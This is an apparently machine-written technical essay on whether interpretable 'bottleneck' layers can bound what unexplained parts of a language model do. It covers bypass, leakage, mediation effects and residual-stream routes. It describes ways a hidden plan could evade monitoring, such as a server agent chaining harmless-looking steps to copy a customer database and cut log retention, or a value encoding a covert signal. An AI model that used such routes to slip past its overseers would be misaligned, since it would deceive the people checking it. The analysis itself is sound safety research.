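# Causal bottleneck arguments for bounding what unexplained parts of a neural network can do

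## The argument and the network parts it refers to

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the program's steps by hand, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover them from the weights and from the values the network computes as it runs. They have explained fragments of large language models, but most of each model remains unexplained. A causal bottleneck argument is one way to draw a conclusion about safety despite this gap. The argument is that if everything that shapes a model's actions has to pass through parts that people can read, then the parts they cannot read can do only limited harm without being noticed.

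The argument depends on dividing the network in two. The *legible part* is a layer, feature, component or output whose content people can read and check. The *opaque part* is everything in the network that nobody has explained, including whatever an explanation leaves over. The reasoning then goes:

1. People can read the legible part, and they read it correctly.
2. The opaque part affects the model's actions only by way of the legible part.
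3. So whatever the opaque part contributes to an action appears in the legible part before the action happens.
4. So someone who reads the legible part can notice that contribution, or at least put a limit on how large it can be.

Suppose an office's staff work behind closed doors and can send out instructions only through one mailbox, where a clerk reads each letter before sending it on. The clerk doesn't need to know what the staff discuss, because any payment they order has to be ordered in a letter. The arrangement fails if the building has a back door, or if the staff write in a code that makes a payment order look like an ordinary greeting.

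In a network, the back door is a *bypass*, a causal path from an opaque part to the action that avoids the legible part. The code is *leakage*, information that a legible variable carries beyond what its label or description says. When no bypass exists, the legible variables form a *causal bottleneck*: every causal path from the earlier part of the model to the action passes through them. In principle, anyone can test for a bottleneck by holding those variables fixed and changing anything upstream, which should leave the action the same. The exact conditions are more complicated, and a real network may meet them only roughly, so much of the research concerns how much bypass and leakage there is.

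A stronger version of the argument involves removing the opaque part entirely. In the comments under Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that portion and leave out any deception in the remaining 0.1%. Someone replied that the "understood" portion might still contain something unexplained in the exact values of its numbers, which is another case of leakage. People also disagree about whether any limit on influence can rule out a hidden plan.

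### Inside a transformer

These language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their design in a way that suits questions about causal routes.

A transformer takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), the token's embedding. From then on the network keeps one running vector at each token position, and every layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the *residual stream*. In small models it has hundreds of dimensions, and in large ones it can have tens of thousands. Leaving aside a rescaling step, its value at one position after *n* layers is just a sum:

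x_n = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_n + m_n)

Here x_0 is the embedding, a_1 is what the attention heads in layer 1 add, m_1 is what that layer's MLP block adds, and so on. The network computes each term nonlinearly from the earlier state of the stream, so the network is not simple even though the stream is a sum.

An *attention head* moves information between positions. It computes a vector from the residual stream at each position it can draw on, averages these vectors weighted by how strongly the current position attends to each, and adds a projection of the average to the stream at the current position. An *MLP block* (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and passes the vector there through simple nonlinear units called neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a made-up example with both. To complete "Nobel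 Peace" with "Prize", a head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two by raising the score for "Prize".

After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the residual stream into one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*. The values computed along the way, in the stream or inside a head or an MLP block, are *activations*. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same once training ends.

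The shared sum may pose a difficulty for the bottleneck argument, because someone who has read everything one head adds to the stream still has not read what the other components add. Elhage and colleagues point out that the embedding even has a direct path to the logits that bypasses every layer.

People can't read meaning directly from a list of several thousand numbers, so researchers look for *features*. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and its strength is how far the current activation extends in that direction. For example, in two dimensions, the activation (3, 1) has a strength of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Researchers have reported directions for the part of speech of the current word and for specific things such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

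Some researchers, though, call something a feature only if people can make sense of it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the word in a purely geometric sense, for any subspace (a direction, or several taken together), and treat what the subspace means as a separate empirical question. The geometric sense is safer here because it separates the claim that a direction exists from the claim that somebody has interpreted it correctly. A feature belongs to the legible part only once the second claim has support.

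### Measuring how much the output moves

Researchers test causal claims about these parts by interfering with them. *Ablation* means removing a component's weights or replacing its output, often with zeros or its average value, to see how the model's behaviour changes. *Patching* means replacing an activation with the value it takes on another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves some activations, and inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", those activations carry information about the landmark.

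A common way to measure how far the output moves towards "Rome" is the logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". It measures precisely how strongly the output favors one answer over the other, but it doesn't measure other changes in the output. Two broader measures are also common.

*Cross-entropy loss* measures how well a model predicts real text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another has losses of 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04. A lower loss means better predictions, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

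*KL divergence* (named for Kullback and Leibler) compares two probability distributions directly, such as a model's output before and after an ablation. It is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all possible tokens, where P is a token's original probability and Q is its new one. Suppose the original model gives Rome 0.5, Paris 0.4 and Madrid 0.1, and the ablated model gives Rome 0.5, Paris 0.1 and Madrid 0.4. Rome contributes nothing because its probability is unchanged, so the KL divergence is 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.1 × ln ¼, or about 0.42.

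If the correct answer was Rome, the loss in that example was 0.69 both before and after the ablation. So an ablation reported to have "barely affected the loss" may still have greatly changed the probabilities of incorrect answers. KL divergence registers any change in the output distribution, which is closer to what a bottleneck argument requires. But as Heimersheim and Nanda note, it also picks up a lot of variation nobody cares about.

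### Where researchers have looked for a legible point

One place to look is the model's internal layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that models have a small set of internal representations they can put into words and use in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The researchers measured how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer shifts the final layer's output, at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. They used this average to translate an activation into a ranked list of words that it makes the model more likely to produce. In a model that other training had made prone to writing malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick".

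This is encouraging for reading a model's unspoken reasoning, but these representations are clearly not a complete bottleneck. When the researchers suppressed them, the model had trouble with complex internal reasoning but still wrote fluently, parsed its input and drew many inferences automatically, all of which reached the output by some other route. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, the researchers concede that well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the readable part entirely.

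Other researchers find the readable units automatically, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People or another language model then describe each feature. The reconstruction is never exact, and the difference between it and the real activation, called the *error term*, belongs to the opaque part.

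The descriptions are also open to doubt. Joshi and colleagues argue that a good description shows when a feature is active on new text, but not what the feature causes. They also cite work in which automatic scoring of such descriptions gave high scores even to random structure. This is a serious concern for a bottleneck argument, because a mislabelled feature looks the same as a legible one until someone checks its effects.

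The last candidate is the text the model writes. Many models produce a *chain of thought*, written reasoning that comes before the answer or action. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that the architecture makes some calculations depend on this text. Within a forward pass, information moves only up through the layers or across to later positions. To get a result from a late layer back to an early one, a standard transformer has to emit a token and read it in again. A calculation with more consecutive steps than one pass can hold must therefore be partly written out in the text. Their measure, *opaque serial depth*, is the length of the longest chain of computation steps between two readable points.

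This bottleneck only limits long reasoning. If a harmful decision takes few consecutive steps, a model can make it within a single pass, without any sign of it in the text.

The measure also depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares the depth of DiffusionGemma, a model that refines its text over a series of passes, with that of the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. If the intermediate states between passes count as unreadable, the upper bound on DiffusionGemma's depth is 28.6 times the ordinary model's. If they count as readable, it is 1.1 times.

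*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for making that judgement before training starts. Roughly, an output counts as an interpretable bottleneck if the model first learned to imitate human-understandable material there, nobody has since added new kinds of output, and nobody has altered the model to treat the tokens as another type of data. The rule is deliberately permissive. Ordinary further training does not disqualify a chain of thought, even if it makes the text illegible, so the rule is good for sorting architectures but does not show that people can follow a particular model's reasoning.

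### What each kind of evidence can answer

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a network's internals into three levels, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example. Observation can show that certain activations accompany refusal. Intervention can show that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim says whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that it complied with. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next.

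The claim that the opaque part acts only through the legible part is a claim about interventions, and it has to hold even on inputs nobody has tried. Patching experiments cannot establish this, because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, their results apply only to the prompts the researcher chose. Averaging over many prompts can also hide rare, large effects. For example, a KL divergence of 10 on one prompt in 100,000, with no change on the rest, averages out to 0.0001.

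| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Theory of causal graphs and of the transformer | What must be true of a bottleneck, and does the residual stream leave room for one? |
| Patching | Which routes carry the difference between two chosen inputs? |
| Ablation | How much does the output change, on average, when a fixed replacement stands in for opaque parts? |
| Adversarial search | How large a change can someone find by trying to cause one? |
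| Proof | What size can the change never exceed, within stated limits? |
| Measurements on learned features | How much of the model's behaviour depends on the error term? |
| Models trained with a readable layer | Can training force predictions through labelled variables, and do those variables carry more than their labels say? |
| Chain of thought | How much computation fits between readable tokens, and does the text reflect the reasoning behind the action? |

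## What a causal bottleneck has to satisfy

In a causal bottleneck, the opaque part of the network must affect the action only through the legible part. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats everything a network computes as one causal graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the second uses the first one's output. The paper calls the nodes between the prompt and the output *mediators*. In this graph, a causal bottleneck is a *cut set*, a set of nodes that every directed path from the opaque part to the action has to cross.

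A toy network has two opaque nodes (U1 and U2), two legible nodes (M1 and M2) and an action A. U1 feeds both legible nodes, U2 feeds only M2, and only M1 and M2 feed A. M1 and M2 together form a cut set, but M2 alone doesn't, because U1 can still reach A through M1. If U2 also fed A directly, M1 and M2 would no longer cut every path. Any cut set would then have to include either A itself or U2, which is opaque.

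In a large network, too, a cut set is easy to find, but the argument needs one that people can interpret before the model acts. The complete state of a layer, at every token position, is a cut set because everything the network computed earlier in the forward pass has to go through it. But that state is thousands of numbers per position, and as Mueller and colleagues point out, we can know that a layer holds some piece of information without knowing how the layer encodes it or what the network does with it. The token the model emits is also a cut set, and anyone can read it, but if that token is the action, the model has already acted by the time someone reads it.

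Unexplained nodes can also sit between the cut set and the action. If the cut set supplies all their inputs, no information bypasses it through them, because the action then depends only on the legible values and the randomness of sampling. These nodes still influence what action follows from the legible values, but that is a separate problem.

A bottleneck claim needs evidence from interventions, because data can satisfy a purely observational definition by accident. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) uses this weaker kind of definition. It calls an internal variable Z a bottleneck if the input X, Z and the output Y form a Markov chain, X → Z → Y, so that once someone knows Z, also knowing X doesn't help them predict Y. Suppose an opaque node has an arrow to the action, but on every test prompt it happens to hold a copy of a legible node. Knowing the opaque value then adds nothing to knowing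 the legible one, and the arrow can't be detected from observation until a prompt makes the two values differ. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) uses this kind of case against conditional mutual information, a standard measure of statistical dependence, which is zero for a copied cause however strong its influence.

### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians use mediation analysis to separate the routes by which a cause produces an effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) explains it with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The drug's *total effect* on recovery is the whole difference it makes when patients behave as they normally would. Its *direct effect* is the difference it makes by routes other than aspirin, and its *indirect effect* is the difference it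 makes by changing how much aspirin patients take. In a network, the opaque part corresponds to the drug, the legible part to the aspirin, and the action to recovery.

The most useful quantity here is the *controlled direct effect*. A researcher gives everyone the same dose of aspirin and then compares treated with untreated patients. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) writes it as

CDE(m) = E{Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)}

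where Y(1, m) is the outcome with treatment when the mediator has the value m, Y(0, m) is the outcome without treatment at the same m, and E is the average. For a network, 1 and 0 become two settings of the opaque part, and Y is 1 if the model takes the harmful action and 0 if it doesn't. If the legible variables form a cut set, this quantity is zero for every pair of settings and at every m.

The condition must hold "at every m" because an effect can be absent at one value of m and present at another. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only in the presence of aspirin. Pearl calls the treatment's effect with aspirin held at its untreated level the *natural* direct effect. It is zero here because this patient takes no aspirin without treatment, but the treatment does have an effect if aspirin is held at some positive dose. Similarly,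 an opaque component could appear to have no effect at the legible values that ordinary prompts produce, yet have one at values that nobody tried.

The same patient shows why we can't find the size of a bypass by subtracting the indirect effect from the total effect. Count recovery as 1. Treatment followed by aspirin gives 1 and no treatment gives 0, so the total effect is 1. Treatment without aspirin gives 0, so the natural direct effect is 0. Aspirin without treatment also gives 0, so the indirect effect is 0. Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but neural networks are not linear. *Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (2020) makes a similar point about the controlled direct effect. Subtracting it from the total effect gives the indirect effect if the treatment and the mediator don't interact, but not in general.

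A researcher can measure a natural effect in a network by running the network twice on the same prompt, saving the legible values from the first run and forcing them into the second. A medical trial can't do the equivalent, because it would need the same person both treated and untreated.

Interpretability researchers, however, mostly measure indirect effects rather than direct ones. According to Mueller and colleagues, they usually change one mediator and record how much the output changes, which is called the mediator's indirect effect. A large indirect effect for a legible feature shows that the feature matters on the prompts tested, but not that nothing else matters, which the bottleneck argument depends on.

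*A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that the controlled direct effect cannot capture the indirect effect. In a perfect bottleneck, the controlled direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is the entire total effect, so the opaque part may still determine everything the model does by influencing variables that people can read.

### How far the opaque part can move the action

Few real networks will give exactly zero, so the argument needs a measure of size. Write m for the values of the legible variables, u for the setting of the opaque part, and u0 for a baseline setting, such as its average. Then p(a | m, u) is the probability of each action a given both. *Worst-case influence* at m is

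max over u in S of D( p(a | m, u), p(a | m, u0) )

where S is the set of permitted settings and D is a measure of how far apart two distributions are, such as KL divergence. A guarantee that covers every situation also has to take the maximum over m. *Average influence* is instead

the mean over test inputs i of D( p(a | m_i, u_i), p(a | m_i, u0) )

where m_i and u_i are the values that the two parts happen to take on input i. The worst case allows someone to pick u in order to do damage, while the average takes whatever turned up in the test set.

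Suppose a model chooses between a safe action and a harmful one, and the legible part favours the safe one by 4 logits. With the opaque part contributing nothing, the harmful action has probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or 0.018. Now let the opaque part add something to the harmful action's logit:

| Largest opaque contribution | Remaining margin for the safe action | Highest probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
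| 0 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.047 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.73 |

With a limit of 1, someone who reads only the legible part can be sure that harm is unlikely on this choice, without knowing what the opaque part computes, whereas with a limit of 5 they can be sure of very little. An average would barely show this difference if large contributions were rare. For example, a contribution of 5 on one prompt in 10,000, with nothing on the rest, raises the average probability of harm only from 0.01799 to 0.01806.

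The result also depends on how the software picks an action. If it always takes the likelier one, an opaque contribution reverses the choice exactly when it exceeds 4. If it samples, even small probabilities accumulate over repeated choices. An agent that faces this choice a hundred times, independently, takes the harmful action at least once with probability 0.84 when the chance each time is 0.018, and with probability 0.99 when it is 0.047. The example is also simple because the two contributions are only added together at the end. When later layers process them together, a small opaque contribution can grow, so limiting its size at an early layer does not by itself limit its effect.

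The result also depends heavily on S, the set of permitted settings. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) faced the same choice in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, which asks how well a simple causal model approximates a detailed one. In their basic definition, the distance between two models is the largest disagreement between their predictions over all "allowed interventions" and all background conditions. But they add that the point of a simple model is often to leave out rare cases. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F is not thinking of the setting in which one corner is superheated and the rest frozen, even though the average temperature is still 70°F.

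Ignoring rare settings is sensible for a thermostat, but it may not be for a hidden plan, because a rare setting is where one would expect to find the trigger. Permitting every conceivable setting isn't much use either, since a large enough opaque vector can overwhelm any legible margin, and most such vectors may never occur. A natural choice for S is every setting that some possible input can produce, but no one can list those, so in practice people have to use a set that is too large or too small. The maximum over S is a valid upper limit if S contains every reachable setting, but not if it leaves some out.

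Beckers and colleagues also define a measure between the average and the maximum. It is the probability, over background conditions, that the two models disagree by at least some amount β. A researcher could similarly measure the share of prompts on which the opaque part changes the probability of harm by more than 0.1. This would count rare large effects and ignore common small ones, but it would still depend on where the prompts came from.

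Janzing and colleagues draw a related distinction between factual and potential influence. In the simplest case, where X is the only cause of Y, factual influence is the mutual information between them under the values X actually takes, and potential influence is the highest mutual information that any distribution of X could produce. They prefer the factual measure because the potential one is sensitive to rare inputs, whose effects are hard to estimate from sparse data. That is a good reason when only data are available, but it is weaker for a neural network, where a researcher can set a rare value by hand and observe the effect, and potential influence is the relevant measure for safety.

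Even a thorough average can miss a variable's influence completely if it combines cases where the variable has opposite effects. Janzing and colleagues give the example of an output that is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips is heads. Forcing the first coin to heads leaves the output at 1 half the time, just as before, so on average the coin seems to do nothing. But when the second coin is held fixed, the first determines the output. If the first coin stands for an opaque variable and the second for a legible one, the example shows why a test of the opaque variable's influence has to hold the legible one fixed. Janzing and colleagues also warn that several arrows in a causal graph can have influence together when each has none alone. Something similar can happen with ablation. If two opaque components store the same instruction and a later component acts when it receives either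 copy, removing one copy changes nothing.

Information theory has had a version of worst-case influence since the 1950s. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) describes *Dobrushin's coefficient* as the largest total variation distance between the output distributions that any two inputs can produce. Total variation distance is the biggest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the opaque part in the logit example can push the logit by up to 1 in either direction, the probability of harm lies between 0.007 and 0.047, so the coefficient is about 0.04. The paper also reports that this coefficient is an upper bound on the corresponding coefficients for KL divergence and mutual information. In the example, at most about 4% of the information that an earlier variable shares with the opaque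 contribution can therefore reach the action by this route.

### What the data-processing inequality adds

If the cut is complete, a standard theorem limits how much the action can reveal about the opaque part. *Mutual information*, written I(U; M), measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, usually in bits. The *data-processing inequality* states that when U affects A only through M, so that U → M → A is a Markov chain,

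I(U; A) ≤ I(U; M)

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains that if you use one variable to predict another, processing the first can't increase your predictive power. So if the legible variables M carry 3 bits about the opaque state U, the action A carries at most 3 bits about U. This result, the data processing inequality, assumes that A is independent of U once M is known. A path from U to A that bypasses M breaks that assumption, so the inequality can't serve as evidence that no such path exists.

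A bound on mutual information also doesn't limit harm, because one bit is enough to decide whether an agent deletes a database. Mutual information doesn't show whether one part of a network influences another, either. The opaque and legible parts both depend on the prompt, so they can share a lot of information even if neither affects the other.

A worst-case measure of information makes the limit more concrete. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, study *maximal leakage*, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing an output can improve someone's chance of guessing any fact about its source. ("Leakage" here means any information that gets through, whether or not a label covers it.) For variables with finitely many values it is

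log of the sum, over outputs y, of the largest p(y | x) for any source value x

Each term in the sum is at most 1, so an output with two possible values can at most double the chance of a correct guess. If an opaque part holds one of eight equally likely plans, a single yes-or-no variable can raise the chance of guessing the plan from 1 in 8 to 1 in 4. Maximal leakage also obeys the data-processing inequality, so an action that depends only on that variable can't reveal more. But the limit is only restrictive for very narrow bottlenecks, because twenty such variables allow a factor of about a million, and a legible variable that holds a real number with many decimal places allows even more.

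Stronger versions of the inequality exist for noisy systems, in which each step destroys some information. Polyanskiy and Wu extend them to whole graphs and interpret the resulting bound as the probability that a path from source to output survives when nodes are removed at random. This doesn't help much inside a transformer, because an ordinary forward pass adds no noise. A noiseless step has a Dobrushin coefficient of 1 unless its output is constant, which makes the bound uninformative.

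A deeper problem is that the data-processing inequality counts information for a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with encryption. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, since someone with enough computation could recover the original from it, but a person who looks at it learns almost nothing. Decrypting the message increases the information that person can use, although the inequality doesn't allow processing to increase ordinary mutual information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues more generally that computation can create information for observers with limited computing power. So a legible variable could contain a message that a later layer can extract but human readers can't.

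### The four conditions

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop, and its legible part has one variable for how angry the customer is and another for whether the customer has asked for a refund. The bottleneck argument can fail here in four ways, and each needs a different test.

The first condition is *no bypass*. It fails if, for example, an opaque component adds directly to the logit for "issue refund". Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes a model with a bypass as f(ĉ, ψ(x)). The predictor f receives both the labelled variables ĉ and an unconstrained representation of the input, ψ(x). The controlled direct effect detects this failure.

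The second requirement is *no leakage*. Suppose the anger variable usually reads 0.80 for an angry customer, but the opaque part writes 0.81 when the account number ends in certain digits. A later layer then approves any refund at 0.81. A human reader would take both values to mean "angry". In Espinosa Zarlenga's notation, a variable leaks information about the task when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where Ĉ is the variable in the network, C is the true label and Y is the correct answer to the task.

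The test for a bypass can't detect this leakage. Holding the anger variable at exactly 0.81 also holds the hidden message fixed, so the action stays the same whatever else changes, and the controlled direct effect is zero. To find it, a researcher has to keep the label fixed while changing the exact value, for instance by replacing every "angry" reading with 0.80 and checking whether any decisions change.

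Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage, because a set of labels is rarely complete. A classifier with no label for scales will have trouble recognising reptiles unless it gets that information some other way. This is a fair point about accuracy, and leakage in trained concept layers may often be this harmless. It's less reassuring for a bottleneck argument, because someone who sees only the labels can't tell whether the leaked information is a missing fact about reptiles or an instruction. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that when labels are incomplete, users can't fully reconstruct the model's reasoning from them.

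The third condition is *a correct reading*, which means that the variable's label must match what the variable responds to. The variable called "anger" might really respond to capital letters, so that a calm customer who types in capitals counts as furious and an angry one who writes politely does not. Joshi and colleagues looked at 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Phrases such as "this layer encodes anger" are a common example, and a bottleneck argument that takes such a phrase at face value also goes beyond the evidence.

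The fourth condition is *an understood use downstream*. Even if the labels are correct and complete, later layers may use the labelled variables in unexpected ways. For example, anger combined with a refund request might make the agent skip the identity check, when everyone assumes that anger makes it apologise more. A supervisor who reads "angry, wants refund" would not know about the skipped check. The supervisor has to know p(a | m), the probability of each action given each combination of legible values, or at least know which combinations are dangerous. Researchers can set the labelled variables by hand and see whether the output changes as an expert would expect. Two yes-or-no variables have four combinations, but forty have about a trillion, so for larger sets researchers also need some understanding of the later layers.

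### An opaque planner without a bypass

Now suppose there really is no bypass. An agent maintains a company's servers, and before each operation it has to write the next step in plain English. A separate program carries out exactly what the step describes and receives nothing else from the model. Over an afternoon the agent writes:

1. Create a backup account for the nightly job.
2. Copy the customer database to the backup account, to test that it restores correctly.
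3. Give the backup account network access, so that it can sync to off-site storage.
4. Shorten log retention to one day to free up disk space.

Any of these actions could be routine, and a supervisor who approves them one by one has no obvious reason to object. But if an opaque planner chose them together, the customer database may leave the company and most of the record may disappear a day later.

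The planner fully satisfies the first condition. If the text of a step is held fixed, the program performs the same operation however the planner is changed, so the planner's controlled direct effect is zero at every step. The planner affects the program only by choosing which step to write. The other three conditions don't obviously fail either. The supervisor reads each sentence correctly and knows what the program will do with it, and the wording need not contain any code.

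The supervisor doesn't see the steps in combination. If m covers the whole afternoon instead of a single step, the dangerous pattern is visible in m, as long as someone knows to look for it. Finding that pattern is much harder than checking steps one at a time. An agent that picks from ten acceptable-looking steps at each of twenty turns has 10²⁰ possible sequences, so its choice among them can carry up to 66 bits about what the planner is doing. The supervisor would have to recognise the harmful sequences before the last step runs.

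## Why the residual stream has no narrow point

The server agent could act only through its written steps. Inside a transformer there is no such restriction, because every block comes with a way around it. If h is the current state of the residual stream and F(h) is what an attention or MLP block adds, the block passes on

h + F(h)

The block controls only the second term. The first is an exact copy of the block's input, so whatever earlier blocks added to the stream gets past this block even if the block doesn't use it.

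### Counting the routes

After two blocks, the stream holds

h_2 = h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2(h_0 + F_1(h_0))

The input can reach h_2 by four routes: around both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, or through both. Each extra block doubles the number of routes, so n blocks give 2^n. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) unrolls the formula this way for image classifiers with the same kind of skip.

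A transformer with 4 layers has 8 blocks, so there are 2^8 = 256 routes from input to output at a single token position. Half of these routes bypass any given block, and the share is larger for an individual head. With 12 heads per layer, a route has 13 options at each attention block (one of the heads, or none) and 2 at each MLP block. That gives 26 options per layer and 26^4 = 456,976 routes in total, of which twelve thirteenths bypass any given head.

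No single head or MLP block can be a causal bottleneck. Reading seven of the eight blocks doesn't solve the problem either, because the skip connections can carry whatever the eighth adds straight to the logits.

Veit and colleagues also tested whether the extra routes matter in practice. They trained a 54-block network to sort small photographs into ten classes, then deleted one block at a time, leaving its skip in place. Deleting any of the few blocks that shrink the image had a modest effect, and deleting any other block made no noticeable difference. In a 15-layer network without skips, deleting any one layer reduced performance to chance. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks in the first network left about a thousandth of the routes, but the error rate was still only about 0.2, compared with 0.9 for guessing.

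However, the number of routes doesn't measure influence. F_2 is nonlinear, so its output doesn't split neatly into a part due to h_0 and a part due to F_1. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this point about the stream in general. Adding a vector v at one layer changes what the later blocks compute, so the state several layers on doesn't just change by v. The 256 routes are paths in a causal graph, and a bottleneck has to cut all of them, even though some may have almost no influence.

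Some evidence suggests that the skip connections carry a lot in large models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B and found that it drops sharply near the middle of the network. The later layers, except the last few, change the stream much less than the early ones do. Most of what reaches the top of that model has therefore passed many blocks with little change.

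### The only complete cut is very wide

The whole residual stream at one depth is still a cut set, but if some token positions are left out, information can bypass the rest. Suppose an opaque MLP block in layer 2 writes something at position 3 of a ten-token prompt, and a head in layer 6 copies it to position 10, where the model predicts the next token. Someone who reads only position 10 after layer 4 misses it.

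A single position is enough for a cut only at the very top of the network. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) notes that the final state at the last position alone drives the next-token prediction. That state is a cut for one token only, since the model can use the internal states of earlier positions when it produces later tokens.

If a model's residual stream has 768 dimensions and the model runs on 512 positions, storing each number in 16 bits, the cut is 768 × 512 × 16 = 6,291,456 bits wide. A single token from a vocabulary of 50,277 carries at most log₂ 50,277 ≈ 15.6 bits, about 400,000 times less.

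| Where | Most it can hold, in bits |
|---|---|
| Whole stream at one depth | 6,291,456 |
| Stream at one position | 12,288 |
| Prompt of 512 tokens | 7,996 |
| One emitted token | 15.6 |

The residual stream has the same width after every layer, so no depth offers a narrower point. Its capacity is 6.3 million bits, but it never holds that much information about its input. A forward pass is deterministic, so the stream can't have more different states than there are different prompts, and a 512-token prompt contains at most about 8,000 bits. Even so, the stream at a single position has more than enough capacity to hold the entire prompt.

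### Links between distant layers

A block can pass information through the stream to a later block even when many others lie between them. Elhage and colleagues describe this with *virtual weights*, the product of the matrix the earlier block uses to write to the stream and the matrix the later block uses to read from it. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, a neuron in layer 1 writes along (0.6, 0.8), and a neuron in layer 9 reads along (1, 0). The virtual weight between them is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. Ignoring rescaling, each unit of activity in the first neuron directly adds 0.6 to the second one's input, although seven layers separate them.

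The message stays in the stream unless some block removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and heads remove information by reading it and writing its negative. They suggest this happens because space in the stream is scarce. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many of the neurons' output directions must overlap, and every overlap creates a virtual weight, whether or not the model benefits from it.

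*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measures how common *interference weights* are. These are linear interactions through the stream, between interpretable components, that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream and no normalisation, and replaced its MLP block with 4,096 learned features plus an error term. They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, which expanded the model from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million weights.

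They scored each weight in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* is the estimated KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without it, averaged over about 537 million tokens of training text. Its *helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

In one of their examples, a one-layer model has to follow "IN" with "E" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The direct route from the current token ranks " Mrs" first, the attention route ranks "ely" first, and the MLP route ranks "ATION" first. "E" wins because it is the one continuation that all three rank fairly highly. Even in a model this small, someone who looked at only one route would predict the wrong output.

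The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the logits points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from the same token, because other routes reliably outweigh it. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to which weights matter.

Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Even after the 70% cut, about 99 million weights remain, 34 times the size of the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, although many of those scores were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues suspect that further progress needs a better set of features rather than a better score.

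The scores are also averages over training text, so something could still get through a link with a low score. The link to "utions" could change the output on an unusual input where other routes didn't counteract it.

### How normalisation connects every direction

Most transformers rescale the stream before a block reads it. The usual methods are LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, and RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proves that LayerNorm maps a feature's direction to another direction that is the same for every input, but divides the feature's strength by a standard deviation computed from the entire vector. A legible feature's strength at the next block therefore depends on everything else in the stream.

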